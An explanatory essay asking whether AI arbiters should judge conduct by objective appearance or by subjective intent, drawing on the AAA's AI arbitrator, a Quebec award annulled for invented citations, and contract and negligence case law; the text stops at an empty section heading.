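# Should AI arbiters judge people by how their conduct looks or by what they intended?

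## The two standards, and what an AI arbiter is

Courts and other decision-makers judge conduct by two kinds of standard. An objective standard measures conduct by how it would look to a reasonable person, or by how it compares with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor had in mind. The reasonable person is an imaginary figure who is ordinary and careful but not perfect. A subjective standard measures conduct by what the actor actually intended, knew or believed. Many legal rules use mixed standards, which combine the two. For example, a contract may mean what its words appear to mean unless the other side knew the writer meant something else.

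The choice of standard can decide a case. A man who takes a stranger's suitcase, sure that it is his own, looks like a thief to anyone watching, but he is not one under a subjective test of dishonesty. A driver who sincerely believes that 90 kilometres an hour is a safe speed past a school is still careless under an objective test.

Lawyers have argued for centuries about which standard suits which kind of question. The same question arises with software that decides disputes or helps to settle them. A language model can read thousands of messages and estimate both what their writer meant and what a reasonable person would have taken them to mean. Few writers have asked directly which estimate should count when an AI system judges between two people.

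### The test, the evidence and the viewpoint

Debates about the two standards often mix up three things. The test is what must be true for a party to win. The evidence is what the arbiter may use to decide whether it is true. The viewpoint is whose perspective the arbiter takes when applying the test, with what information and at what moment.

A rule might make a woman liable only if she knew that a cheque was forged. This test is subjective, but nobody can observe her knowledge directly. The arbiter has to work from things that other people could see or read: the odd price she paid for the cheque, a friend's email warning her, her hurry to cash it. Her own testimony is also outward behaviour, and it may be false. The result is inferred intent, an estimate of what someone meant or knew, based on evidence rather than a reliable statement by that person. An AI arbiter's lack of access to minds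 does not force it to use objective tests, because human judges have no such access either and decide subjective questions every day. Arbiters differ in how accurate their inferences are and how much private material they need to make them.

An objective test usually still takes account of some of what was in the actor's mind, such as what he knew. If a mechanic told a driver in the morning that his brakes were failing, and he drove anyway and hit someone, the warning is part of the case because a reasonable driver who had heard it would have left the car at home. The person he hit may want to search his messages to prove that he had been warned. The test is still objective because he is judged by what a reasonable person would have done with the warning, not by his own view of what to do.

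Separate rules of evidence and procedure therefore determine whether an arbiter may read people's private papers, so it could be allowed to read them under an objective standard or barred from reading them under a subjective one.

How conduct looks depends on the observer's viewpoint, which gets less attention than it deserves. The order "send the usual" means nothing to a passer-by but something exact to a supplier who has filled it every month for ten years. Both readings are objective, because neither depends on what the buyer privately had in mind, yet they give different answers. Time also matters, since a decision that was reasonable on Monday's information can look foolish on Friday's. An instruction asking a model what "a reasonable person" would have thought is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose position that person is in and what they know.

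### Judges, arbitrators, mediators and platforms

An arbiter is anyone who decides a dispute between others or helps to settle it. Some arbiters have much more power over the outcome than others.

A judge's power comes from the state. Judges can summon unwilling parties, order people to produce documents and have their judgments enforced, and a higher court can usually correct their mistakes. An arbitrator is a private person whose decision, called an award, the parties have agreed to accept. Courts will enforce an award much as they enforce a judgment, but in most places they will not rehear the merits, so an arbitrator's error of law can be harder to undo than a judge's.

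Mediators carry offers, test each side's case and suggest terms, but nothing binds the parties until they sign. A platform moderator, whether an employee or a program, applies a company's terms of service and can refund a payment, take down a post or close an account. These decisions take effect at once, although the loser can often go to court.

A bad guess about someone's intentions does much more damage in a binding award than in a mediator's suggestion, which either side can ignore. None of these arbiters can freely choose the standard, which ordinarily comes from the governing law or the parties' agreement.

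### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

An AI system could fill any of these roles, wholly or in part. The best-documented example is in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, administers arbitrations and keeps a roster of arbitrators. It received almost 12,000 business-to-business cases in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch of its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. The developers trained the system on past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

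The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) set out the procedure. Both parties must opt in, and if either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The claimant pays $2,500 and has ten business days to file a written argument, evidence and legal authority. The respondent then has ten business days to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI summarises each side's filings, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party can have that person replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias.

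According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI then lists the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses each one, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator may approve the draft, change it or rewrite it from scratch, and then signs and issues the award. The parties see neither the analysis of the key issues nor the draft. Once they have the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct typing or arithmetic errors, but not to reconsider the claims.

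The association says on its website that the AI is "mainly" a tool for analysis and summary, and insists that only the human decides. Under the rules, however, parties who choose the process consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" that the human reviews and finalises. The second description of the AI's role seems more candid, because an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft, with reasons attached, may be slow to depart from it. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how far the arbitrator departed from it.

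The provision that matters most for questions of intent limits the AI and the human to the submitted record, meaning the documents and messages that the parties themselves provide. The rules contain no stage at which either can demand more. Mayer Brown point out that the restriction to documents also excludes disputes that turn on testimony or a witness's credibility. In October 2025 the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suited "complex or subjective cases." So the system started with cases far from the hardest disputes about states of mind, but it could not avoid such disputes altogether, because a file of emails can easily raise the question of who knew what.

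By early December 2026, the American Arbitration Association had widened the service to cover two-party, documents-only commercial disputes as well as construction ones. According to its *Release Notes*, the platform in July still accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. The notes also list known faults, including one that may make a case page wrongly show that a claimant filed no position statement. This error matters because the process relies only on the submitted record, and the association asks parties who notice it to get in touch so that it can check that the arbitrator has everything.

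There is little evidence of actual use. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The July notes mention duplicate emails going out after final awards, which suggests that awards, or at least trial runs of them, had begun by then. The association's page in December still gave no number of cases or awards.

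That page did advertise cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. The association had given nearly the same figures in its October 2025 answers, which attributed them to "early testing" before the launch, so they cannot have originally come from decided cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* includes a larger claim, that case time falls from 60–75 days to 30–45. The three filing periods alone can last six weeks, so the 30-day figure presumably assumes that parties file early. The AAA's system is good evidence of how a careful institution designs an AI arbiter, but there is so far almost no evidence of whether such an arbiter decides well.

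The service can also act as more than one kind of arbiter. Parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, which makes it closer to a mediator's proposal, and they can pause the case for up to 30 days to try mediation. Until a correction noted in July 2026, the filing page selected a binding award by default; users now have to choose. A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, takes one party's submission and returns a non-binding simulated outcome.

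### An award annulled in Quebec

Parties to an AAA case know that an AI will write the first draft. In Montreal, however, two parties found signs of AI in an award they had expected a human arbitrator to write alone. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court decided the case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, on 22 April 2026. A care provider, Centre de santé Osman, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for a period before its first client arrived. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the contract allowed 90 days for a written objection, but the objection came in August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late, and Osman and its trade association asked the court to annul the award.

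Their first argument was that so short a deadline offended public policy. It failed, for reasons that show how hard an arbitrator's decision is to overturn. A Quebec court can annul an award only on listed grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a party's inability to present its case, or a departure from the agreed procedure. A mistake of law is not one of them, so a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands.

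The second argument succeeded. In his own reasoning, the arbitrator had relied on one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The court decisions and the earlier award did not exist, and the reference numbers for the decisions led to unrelated rulings. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use, but Justice Sheehan replied that civil proof requires only a balance of probabilities. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's judgment, so delegation was a serious breach of the agreed procedure. Because the invented authorities were central to his award, a proper check might have led him to reconsider. The court ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator.

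Justice Sheehan left room for AI. Arbitrators may use research assistants and drafting help, and an award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor point. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on an arbitration blog, the judgment appears to be the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. Bloomberg Government describes an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, as an early cautionary tale. The claimant in that case accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute.

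Consent probably separates the AAA's process from the one in Quebec. If the wrong was departing from what the parties had agreed, parties who agree to an AI draft have much less to complain about, although a human who signed the draft unread could still face the same charge. That inference goes beyond what the Quebec Superior Court decided. The judge could not see directly how the arbitrator had worked, so he inferred it from the footnotes.

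In discussing decisions that may depend on the "subjective characteristics of the parties", Justice Sheehan's judgment lists a general inability to take account of human values among the risks of AI. He reasoned that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. That describes older rule-based software better than it describes language models, and experiments are needed to find out what language models can infer about people.

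### The wall dispute

A simple invented case makes the standards easier to compare. Ana texts Ben, a builder, "Do whatever the back wall needs." She means plastering, a job worth $900. Ben is inexperienced but tries his best. He rebuilds the wall for $9,000 and cracks a neighbour's pipe in the process, which costs $2,000 to repair. Ana and Ben take the dispute to an AI arbiter. From the submitted record, a model estimates a 70% probability that Ben knew she meant plastering. Ben also wrote private messages to his brother about the job, which might reveal more, but nobody has submitted them.

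The dispute contains three questions, and the law does not treat them alike.

- **What did Ana and Ben agree?** The difference between the two jobs is $8,100. Contract law mostly goes by how a reasonable person in Ben's position would have read the text, with an exception if he knew what Ana really meant.
- **Was Ben careful?** This concerns the cracked pipe and the $2,000. Negligence law compares his work with that of a reasonably competent builder.
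- **Was Ben dishonest?** If he knew that Ana wanted plaster and rebuilt the wall anyway in order to charge ten times as much, he may have committed fraud, and criminal law looks chiefly to what was in his mind.

Ben's effort and his knowledge are separate facts. He may have laid every brick as well as he could while knowing that Ana had not asked for bricks. The 70% estimate concerns only his knowledge, so it has no bearing on whether he handled the pipe with care. It could matter a good deal to the agreement because of the exception for known meaning, and it is central to the accusation of dishonesty. If the estimate is accurate, 70% is enough for a civil claim, which has to be shown only to be more likely than not. It is far too low for a criminal conviction, since it leaves a 30% chance that Ben misunderstood her.

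In principle, a service like the AAA's would suit the quarrel over the price if Ana and Ben both opted in, because it involves two parties, a claim for money and a few documents. However, the $2,500 filing cost would be almost a third of the amount in dispute. The neighbour could not join, because the rules exclude cases with more than two parties. No arbitrator could convict Ben of a crime, though one might have to decide whether he had been honest in order to settle who pays. Ben's messages to his brother would not be considered unless somebody filed them. Ana does not have them, but Ben does, and he would have an obvious reason to file them if they showed an honest misunderstanding. Not filing them might therefore count slightly against him, or it might only mean that he considers them private.

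## Contract: words are held to their reasonable meaning

The $8,100 between Ana and Ben is a question of contract, and judges in English-speaking countries start with how the parties' words and conduct appear rather than what the parties intended. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty claimed that a word means just what he wants it to mean. Goddard (1987), in *The myth of subjectivity*, imagines a lawyer warning Humpty Dumpty that a court would care only about how a reasonable man would understand the word.

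That warning leaves out the exceptions, most of which depend on what the other person knew.

### Promises that nobody meant to make

In 1903 a man named Embry ran the sample department of a wholesale dry goods company in St. Louis for $2,000 a year. His written contract ran out on 15 December. Eight days later, by his account, he told the company's president, Thomas McKittrick, that he would quit immediately unless he got a contract for another year. McKittrick asked how the department was getting along, and Embry said they were very busy getting salesmen out on the road. "Go ahead, you're all right," McKittrick replied. "Get your men out and don't let that worry you." Embry went back to work. In February the company told him that it was cutting costs and would let him go on 1 March.

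McKittrick remembered the conversation differently. He said he had told Embry that he was busy with the next day's stockholders' meeting and could not take the matter up until later. The trial judge instructed the jury that even Embry's version made a contract only if both men had intended one. The St. Louis Court of Appeals held in *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*, that this instruction was wrong. If a reasonable man would have taken McKittrick's answer as a promise of another year's work, and Embry did take it that way, there was a contract, whatever McKittrick privately intended. The judges thought the answer Embry reported could mean nothing else, since he had just threatened to leave. They still sent the case back, because the objective test depended on what McKittrick had actually said, and the two men disagreed about that.

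The judges relied partly on an English case, *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which Mr Justice Blackburn gave the classic statement of the rule. If a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he was accepting the other side's terms, and the other side makes the contract in that belief, he has to perform as though he had meant to agree. The other side must therefore actually hold the belief, and the belief must be reasonable.

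Four years after *Embry*, the American judge Learned Hand stated the rule more starkly in *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank*. Even if twenty bishops proved that a man had meant something unusual by his words, Hand wrote, the law would still hold him to their usual meaning, unless there had been a mutual mistake or something similar. On that view, perfect evidence of a private intention makes no difference. The setting may explain some of the severity. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *National City Bank v. Hotchkiss* (1913) recounts, a bankruptcy trustee was suing the bank to recover securities, on the ground that their transfer had favoured the bank over other creditors. Those creditors stood to lose if the bank could rely on a private understanding with its customer. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court decision, which is a little softer than Hand's rule, courts may go far to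 carry out an intention that bank and customer both understood, but not one that is doubtful or at odds with the main facts.

*Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, was a harder test of the rule because the defendant had a witness to his real intention. One Saturday night in December 1952, W. O. Lucy, a lumberman and farmer, went into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant with a bottle of whiskey and bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. After thirty or forty minutes of talk, Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he and his wife agreed to sell, and both signed it. Zehmer argued that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and only wanted Lucy to admit to not having the money. He and his wife both testified that he had whispered to her that it was a joke, so that Lucy would not hear.

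The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, since he had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign it too and had discussed what the sale would include. But they held that a joke would have made no difference. Lucy believed, with good reason, that the sale was serious, and the next day he arranged for his brother to put up half the money. Zehmer offered the whisper as proof of his real intention, but it also showed that he had hidden that intention from Lucy. The court accepted that Zehmer's private meaning could have counted if Lucy had known about it.

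### Whose reading counts

Judges who agree on an "objective" reading can still disagree about whose reading counts. Suppose Clara, who runs a café, orders bread from Dev by text. For three years they have used "a dozen" to mean thirteen loaves, and she has paid for thirteen. One evening she types "two dozen tomorrow" when she means three dozen. Dev, half asleep, misreads the message as "ten dozen".

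| Viewpoint | Reading | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, the speaker | Three dozen, at thirteen each | 39 |
| Dev, the actual addressee | Ten dozen, at thirteen each | 130 |
| A reasonable baker in Dev's place, who knows their past orders | Two dozen, at thirteen each | 26 |
| A stranger reading over Dev's shoulder | Two dozen, at twelve each | 24 |

Blackburn's rule holds Clara to what a reasonable baker would have understood her message to mean, provided that Dev understood it that way too. If he had, and had baked 26 loaves, Clara would have to pay for them even though she wanted 39. He cannot charge her for 130, because no reasonable baker would have read the message as an order for 130. In practice, a court will assume that the listener understood what a reasonable listener would have, until somebody proves otherwise.

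Some judges have preferred to give the words the meaning that a stranger overhearing the parties would give them. The lawyer J. R. Spencer attacked this view in 1973, calling it the theory of the "fly on the wall". He asked where the eavesdropper would listen if one party was in Cornwall and the other in Wales. The eavesdropper would also need to have heard all the earlier negotiations, and in some decided cases would have needed to crack codes or understand Ukrainian. Spencer's best example concerns two immigrants with little English who agree on the sale of a "bull", each believing that the word means a cow. Under the eavesdropper's reading, both would be bound to a sale that neither wanted.

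Samek (1974), in *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Rule in L'Estrange v. Graucob*, agreed that nobody should take the fly on the wall seriously, but he did not find the result about the bull absurd. He argued that a shared thought should not automatically bind two people, because they can have the same thing in mind without having agreed to anything. He would let the outward agreement stand and have the court relieve the parties where fairness required it. This argument works for people who have merely thought alike, but it is less convincing for the immigrants, who talked to each other, used the same word and understood each other perfectly.

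The choice of viewpoint can change the legal result even when the same person wins. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), Mrs Johnson signed an agreement to sell ten acres for $15,000, thinking the price was $15,000 an acre. Mr Taylor knew of her mistake and took steps to keep her from discovering it. The High Court of Australia held that there was a contract, because the two had outwardly agreed, but that she could have it set aside because he had behaved badly. *A Uniform Approach to Contract Formation and Interpretation* (McLauchlan, 2025) argues that there should have been no contract, because nobody in Mr Taylor's position, knowing what he knew, could reasonably have believed that she was offering ten acres for $15,000. Mr Taylor loses on either view, but if he had already resold the land to someone who knew nothing of the mistake, that buyer would usually be safer if the original contract had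 been valid until a court cancelled it than if it had never existed.

A language model given only the disputed message reads it much as the stranger at Dev's shoulder does. To read it as a reasonable baker would, the model needs the submitted record to include the three years of orders.

### Mistakes that the other side knew about

Actual intent defeats the outward meaning most simply when the listener knows that the words are wrong. In 1938 the London firm Colin & Shields was negotiating to sell Argentine hare skins to Louis-Levie Hartog, a Belgian furrier. The two sides had always discussed prices per skin, and the firm had last quoted 10 pence each for winter hares. It then sent an offer of 30,000 skins, mistakenly priced per pound. A skin weighs about a third of a pound, so the price of the winter hares fell to roughly 3 pence each. Hartog accepted, and sued when the firm refused to deliver.

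Hartog lost because the judge in *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) concluded that he must have realised, and did in fact know, that the offer was a mistake. The judge had no confession, so he inferred what Hartog himself knew from the custom of the trade, the earlier letters, the absurdly low price and a hurried resale on the day the offer arrived.

The exception covers mistakes about the terms but usually not mistakes about the goods. Hughes, the buyer in *Smith v Hughes*, trained racehorses and wanted old oats. Smith, a farmer, showed him a sample of new oats and sold him oats that matched it. Suppose that Smith noticed the error and said nothing. If Hughes merely believed that the oats were old, he still had to pay, since a seller who has not misled the buyer need not correct him. But if Hughes believed that Smith was *promising* old oats, and Smith knew this, Smith could not hold him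 to a contract that lacked that promise. The judges ordered a new trial because they feared that the jury had missed this distinction.

A more recent case shows what evidence the exception can bring in. In January 2003 the Singapore online retailer Digilandmall listed a commercial laser printer at $66. In the early hours of the 13th, six friends ordered 1,606 of them after searching the web for the real price, according to the headnote of the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004). In all, 784 people placed orders, but each of the six ordered at least a hundred printers. The court called their knowledge the most controversial issue in the case. The commentary *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (2004) notes that the evidence included emails, instant messages and texts. The trial judge held the orders void, and the buyers lost their appeal.

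### Meanings that both sides shared

Sometimes both parties to a contract use a word in the same unusual sense. Under section 201 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, usually called the Restatement (Second), that shared meaning prevails. The Restatement is a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, although it is not binding. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* illustrates the rule with a contract for horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein". If the buyer and seller both know that their trade treats 49.5% as good enough, 49.5% satisfies the contract. In another illustration, a builder charges by the square yard of a bridge deck's concrete surface. Both sides' estimates counted only the top, so the builder cannot bill for the sides and the underside.

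English judges have been more cautious. In *The Karen Oltmann* (1976), the hirer of a ship for 24 months could end the hire "after 12 months' trading" and tried to do so in month 17. The court held that this was too late, because the negotiations showed that both sides had used "after" to mean at the end of the twelfth month, not at any time from then on. But in 2009 the House of Lords called this use of negotiations an illegitimate exception to the rule against such evidence. In 2015 the judge George Leggatt wrote that what the parties actually meant is irrelevant when a court interprets a contract. New Zealand's Supreme Court, by contrast, accepted the *Karen Oltmann* principle in *Bathurst Resources* (2021).

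McLauchlan argues that the English position confuses two kinds of evidence. He would exclude testimony about what each party privately had in mind, but let a court look at messages between the parties that show a common understanding, which an outsider can read as easily as the contract itself. He describes a New Zealand judge who found that two companies had both believed they had a binding deal, but treated that belief as irrelevant because the test was what a reasonable person would have inferred. McLauchlan calls this "objectivity gone mad". He seems right about that case, since neither company would have been surprised to be held to a deal that both thought they had made.

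Critics reply that judges will have too many old drafts and emails to read, and that outsiders who rely on a written contract cannot see its history. McLauchlan answers that judges can make parties pay for filing irrelevant papers, and can give less weight to background when a document is likely to pass to outsiders. A model that reads a thousand emails in minutes weakens the first objection, but it does not help an outsider who never saw them. American courts are also divided. As of 2009, courts in thirty-eight states kept mainly to the text of a written contract, and courts in nine took the Restatement's broader approach.

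### Correcting the document

If the parties agreed on one thing and wrote down another, a court can correct the document. English and New Zealand lawyers call this rectification, and Americans call it reformation. McLauchlan gives the example of Sam, who signs an agreement to sell Betty two lots of land for $400,000 and then says he meant $400,000 per lot.

If Betty thought that $400,000 was the price for both lots, and Sam had given her good reason to think so, she gets both for that sum. If she knew or ought to have known that he meant the price of one lot, she cannot enforce the document, and ordinarily there is no contract. To get $800,000, Sam has to show that they both intended a price per lot, or that Betty led him reasonably to believe that she accepted one. For example, if all their discussions had been in prices per lot, and she noticed the missing words and kept quiet, a court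 would rewrite the price.

Rectification corrects a document that misrecords an agreement, and judges have refused to use it when the mistake lay elsewhere. In *Rose v Pim* (1953), an Egyptian customer wanted "feveroles", which both the English buyer and the seller assumed were just horsebeans. They agreed on horsebeans in conversation and again in writing, and later found that the customer wanted something else. Lord Justice Denning would not change the contract, because their mistake was about what feveroles were and the document correctly recorded what they had said to each other.

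### When the meanings differ

Under sections 20 and 201 of the Restatement, most of these results depend on how what one party knew compares with what the other knew. Suppose a buyer and a seller attach different meanings to the same words. The buyer's meaning prevails if the seller knew it and the buyer did not know the seller's. It also prevails if the seller only had reason to know it and the buyer had no reason to know the seller's. The same rules protect the seller when the positions are reversed. A person has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same information would have worked it out, so this part of the test is objective even though it starts from what that person knew.

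If both parties are equally innocent or equally at fault, neither party's meaning prevails, and if they misunderstood each other on an important point, there is no contract. The classic example is a sale of cotton to arrive from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed at materially different times, and each party had a different one in mind. The court found no binding contract, and its rule later became section 20, according to the judgment in *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). New Mexico's model jury instructions include nearly the same rule (NMOneSource, 1991).

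Often it is hard to prove what the parties knew, and then the side with the burden of proof loses. In the American case *Frigaliment* (1960), a buyer ordered "chicken" and complained that it received old stewing birds instead of young ones fit for frying. The buyer lost because it could not show that the word had the narrower sense. McLauchlan suspects that the seller would also have lost if it had sued, since both readings were equally reasonable.

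The two sections have had critics from the start. In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation Under the Restatement*, Palmer thought the draft rules would deny a contract in some cases where courts should and almost certainly would find one, and would impose a contract in other cases where there should be none.

### Starting from intent: the UN sales convention and France

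The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, in force since 1988, reaches similar results in the opposite order. Under Article 8, a court first reads a party's statement as that party intended it, if the other side knew the intention or "could not have been unaware" of it. The first step is therefore the known-mistake rule, which English lawyers treat as an exception. If that step fails, the court asks how a reasonable person of the same kind as the other side would have understood the statement in the same circumstances. At both steps it considers everything relevant, including the negotiations, the parties' habits with each other and their later conduct. "Could not have been unaware" also seems stricter than "had reason to know", because it suggests an intention too obvious to miss, not just one that a careful reader would have worked out.

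Under Article 1188 of the French Civil Code, a judge first looks for the parties' common intention and does not stop at the literal sense of their words. If the judge cannot find one, the judge reads the contract as a reasonable person in the same situation would. Samek traces the idea of a contract as a union of minds to continental Europe, and notes that English-speaking lawyers kept repeating it in Latin long after their courts had adopted the objective view.

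French and English law differ most when both parties privately meant the same unusual thing. A French judge should begin with that shared meaning, whereas an English judge may refuse to look at the negotiations that would prove it. When the parties meant different things, they had no common intention, so the French judge also turns to what a reasonable person would have understood.

### What Ben knew or had reason to know

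Ana wrote, "Do whatever the back wall needs." Her message means what a reasonable builder who knew what Ben knew would take it to mean. A passer-by without that knowledge would read it as permission for anything from a coat of paint to a new wall. If Ana had spent the previous week sending Ben photographs of flaking plaster, the reasonable builder would plaster. If she had written that the wall was leaning and she feared for her children, he would at least consider rebuilding it. The wall's condition matters too, because a sound wall does not need replacing, however broadly Ana worded her permission.

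Under section 201, if Ben knew that Ana meant plastering and she did not know that he read her text differently, the job was plastering, and he can claim only $900 under the contract. The result is the same if he did not know but should have, and she had no reason to expect a misunderstanding. If Ben reasonably took her to mean rebuilding, and Ana should have seen that he would, she owes $9,000 even though she wanted only plastering. If they were equally innocent or equally careless, they never agreed on the job. Ben would then have no contract price to claim, though other rules might give him something for the benefit Ana received. A French judge would probably reach much the same results. The UN convention would not apply, because this is building work and not an international sale of goods.

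The model's 70% estimate that Ben knew what Ana meant therefore decides the case only if a reasonable builder would have read the text as an order to rebuild, but other evidence suggests Ben knew she wanted plaster. His messages to his brother would matter most in that situation, because they might show knowledge that his exchange with Ana doesn't. If any reasonable builder would have understood from Ben and Ana's messages that she wanted plaster, she wins without anyone having to ask what Ben knew.

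Even then, the arbiter has to ask the model the right question. If Ben knew that Ana was ordering only plaster, she owes $900. But he may have known only that she expected plaster to be enough, while she was in fact leaving the decision to him. In that case, like the racehorse trainer, she was mistaken about the subject of the agreement and not about its terms. She might then have to pay the $9,000 if the wall did need rebuilding and Ben had not misled her. If the arbiter asks only whether Ben "knew she wanted plastering", the model could give a probability of 70% in either situation.

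## Negligence: doing one's best is not enough

The cracked pipe differs from the price of the wall because Ben never promised the neighbour anything, so there are no words to interpret. The neighbour's claim is for negligence, the civil wrong of harming someone through a lack of reasonable care. Ben would naturally answer that he is new to the trade and did his best. English judges rejected that defence in 1837, and courts in English-speaking countries have mostly followed them since.

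### The hayrick

In 1835 a Shropshire man named Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that his neighbour Vaughan let to tenants. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire. People disagreed about whether this rick would, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. When he was advised to take it down, Menlove, who had insured his own stock, said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the rick still burst into flames, possibly because of the chimney. The fire spread through his barn and stables to Vaughan's cottages and destroyed them.

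The trial judge in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, the lawyer said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The lawyer called ordinary prudence too uncertain a measure and pointed out that judges had recently stopped requiring it of people who accepted bills of exchange (tradable orders to pay money) and had gone back to requiring only honesty.

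Chief Justice Tindal thought that the lawyer's own test was the uncertain one. Under it, liability would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", which amounted to no rule at all. Juries, he thought, had always been able to say what a prudent man would have done. Tindal borrowed this standard from older decisions about people who looked after other people's goods, though lawyers often credit this case with inventing the reasonable person.

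Menlove might well have lost under his own test, because he said he would chance it, which means he had noticed the danger. Another judge, also called Vaughan, thought Menlove had been counting on his insurance. A third said the only reason to disturb the verdict would be to increase the damages. The objective rule is much harsher on people who could not have done better, but Menlove probably could have.

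### Holmes and the awkward neighbour

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, gave the rule its best-known defence in *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* (1881). One of his reasons was that nobody can measure a person's powers and limitations precisely. He found it more satisfactory to argue that people who live together have to give up some of their peculiarities for the general good. A man who is born hasty and awkward may have his defects "allowed for in the courts of Heaven", but his accidents trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless on purpose, so they are entitled to insist that he meet their standard.

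Holmes imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought hard about what a prudent man would do and then did it. Even if the jurors believe him, they still have to decide whether they think his conduct was prudent.

But Holmes argued at length against making people pay for all the harm they cause. Under his rule, a careful person who has an unavoidable accident owes nothing. He also thought people must be able to know the standard in advance, so he wanted judges to keep replacing the general question with specific rules. His oldest example was a law of King Alfred about a man who impales himself on a spear that someone else is carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if the two were level.

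Better data about individuals would weaken Holmes's practical reason but not his other one. Even if we could measure a man's clumsiness perfectly, the neighbour whose window he broke would suffer the same loss.

### Which personal features count

Holmes made an exception for a distinct defect that everybody can recognise, such as blindness. Modern courts make several exceptions, and *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) collects the American ones.

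Courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. In the Australian case *McHale v Watson* (1966), a boy of twelve threw a sharpened piece of metal at a wooden post and hit a nine-year-old girl in the eye. The High Court judged him by the standard of an ordinary twelve-year-old, and she lost her case. Children who do adult activities such as driving a car or a powerboat usually have to meet the adult standard.

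Courts compare a person who has a physical disability with a careful person who has the same disability. In *Fink v. City of New York* (1954), a fire engine with its alarm sounding hit a deaf man, and the court did not blame him for failing to hear it. This standard can also require extra precautions, so a blind pedestrian who goes out with neither a cane nor a guide dog may share the blame for an accident.

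Special skill can raise the standard of care. A Massachusetts court expected more of a hockey coach in *Everett v. Bucky Warren* (1978) because of his long experience with the game. But judges are not consistent about this. A Maryland court declined to hold a professional racing driver to more than ordinary care.

Inexperience does not lower the standard of care. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston, a learner driver taking lessons from a friend, panicked on a bend and hit a lamp post, breaking his knee. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a qualified driver. Lord Denning reasoned that the objective test "eliminates the personal equation", as quoted in PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*. For a time, Australian courts allowed learners to owe less care to their supervisors, but the High Court of Australia ended that exception in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief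 Justice Gleeson reasoned that a supervisor who fails to look after his own safety can lose part of his damages, so courts need not also lower the driver's standard.

Mental illness is the hardest case. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with undiagnosed paranoid schizophrenia came to his nephew's home during an acute episode. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015), he fetched a petrol can and a lighter from his car. He set himself on fire and burned his nephew, who claimed on the uncle's household insurance. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the uncle had not acted voluntarily. *Liability in negligence of the mentally ill* (Orchard, 2016) explains that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and applied the ordinary objective standard. The New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2015) notes an exception for a defendant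 whose condition entirely eliminates responsibility. Holmes had been more lenient, and thought pronounced insanity should excuse anyone it plainly prevented from taking care.

The usual explanation for this strictness is that mental illness is hard to verify. Ben-Shahar and Porat are not persuaded, since courts already examine the mental development of individual children. There is a better philosophical case for strictness. Sandy Steel, in *Reasonable You*, points out that punishment condemns a person and so seems to require blame, whereas compensation may require only that one person failed in a duty not to harm another. On that view, the nephew could deserve the money even if his uncle was not to blame.

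### Pricing a precaution

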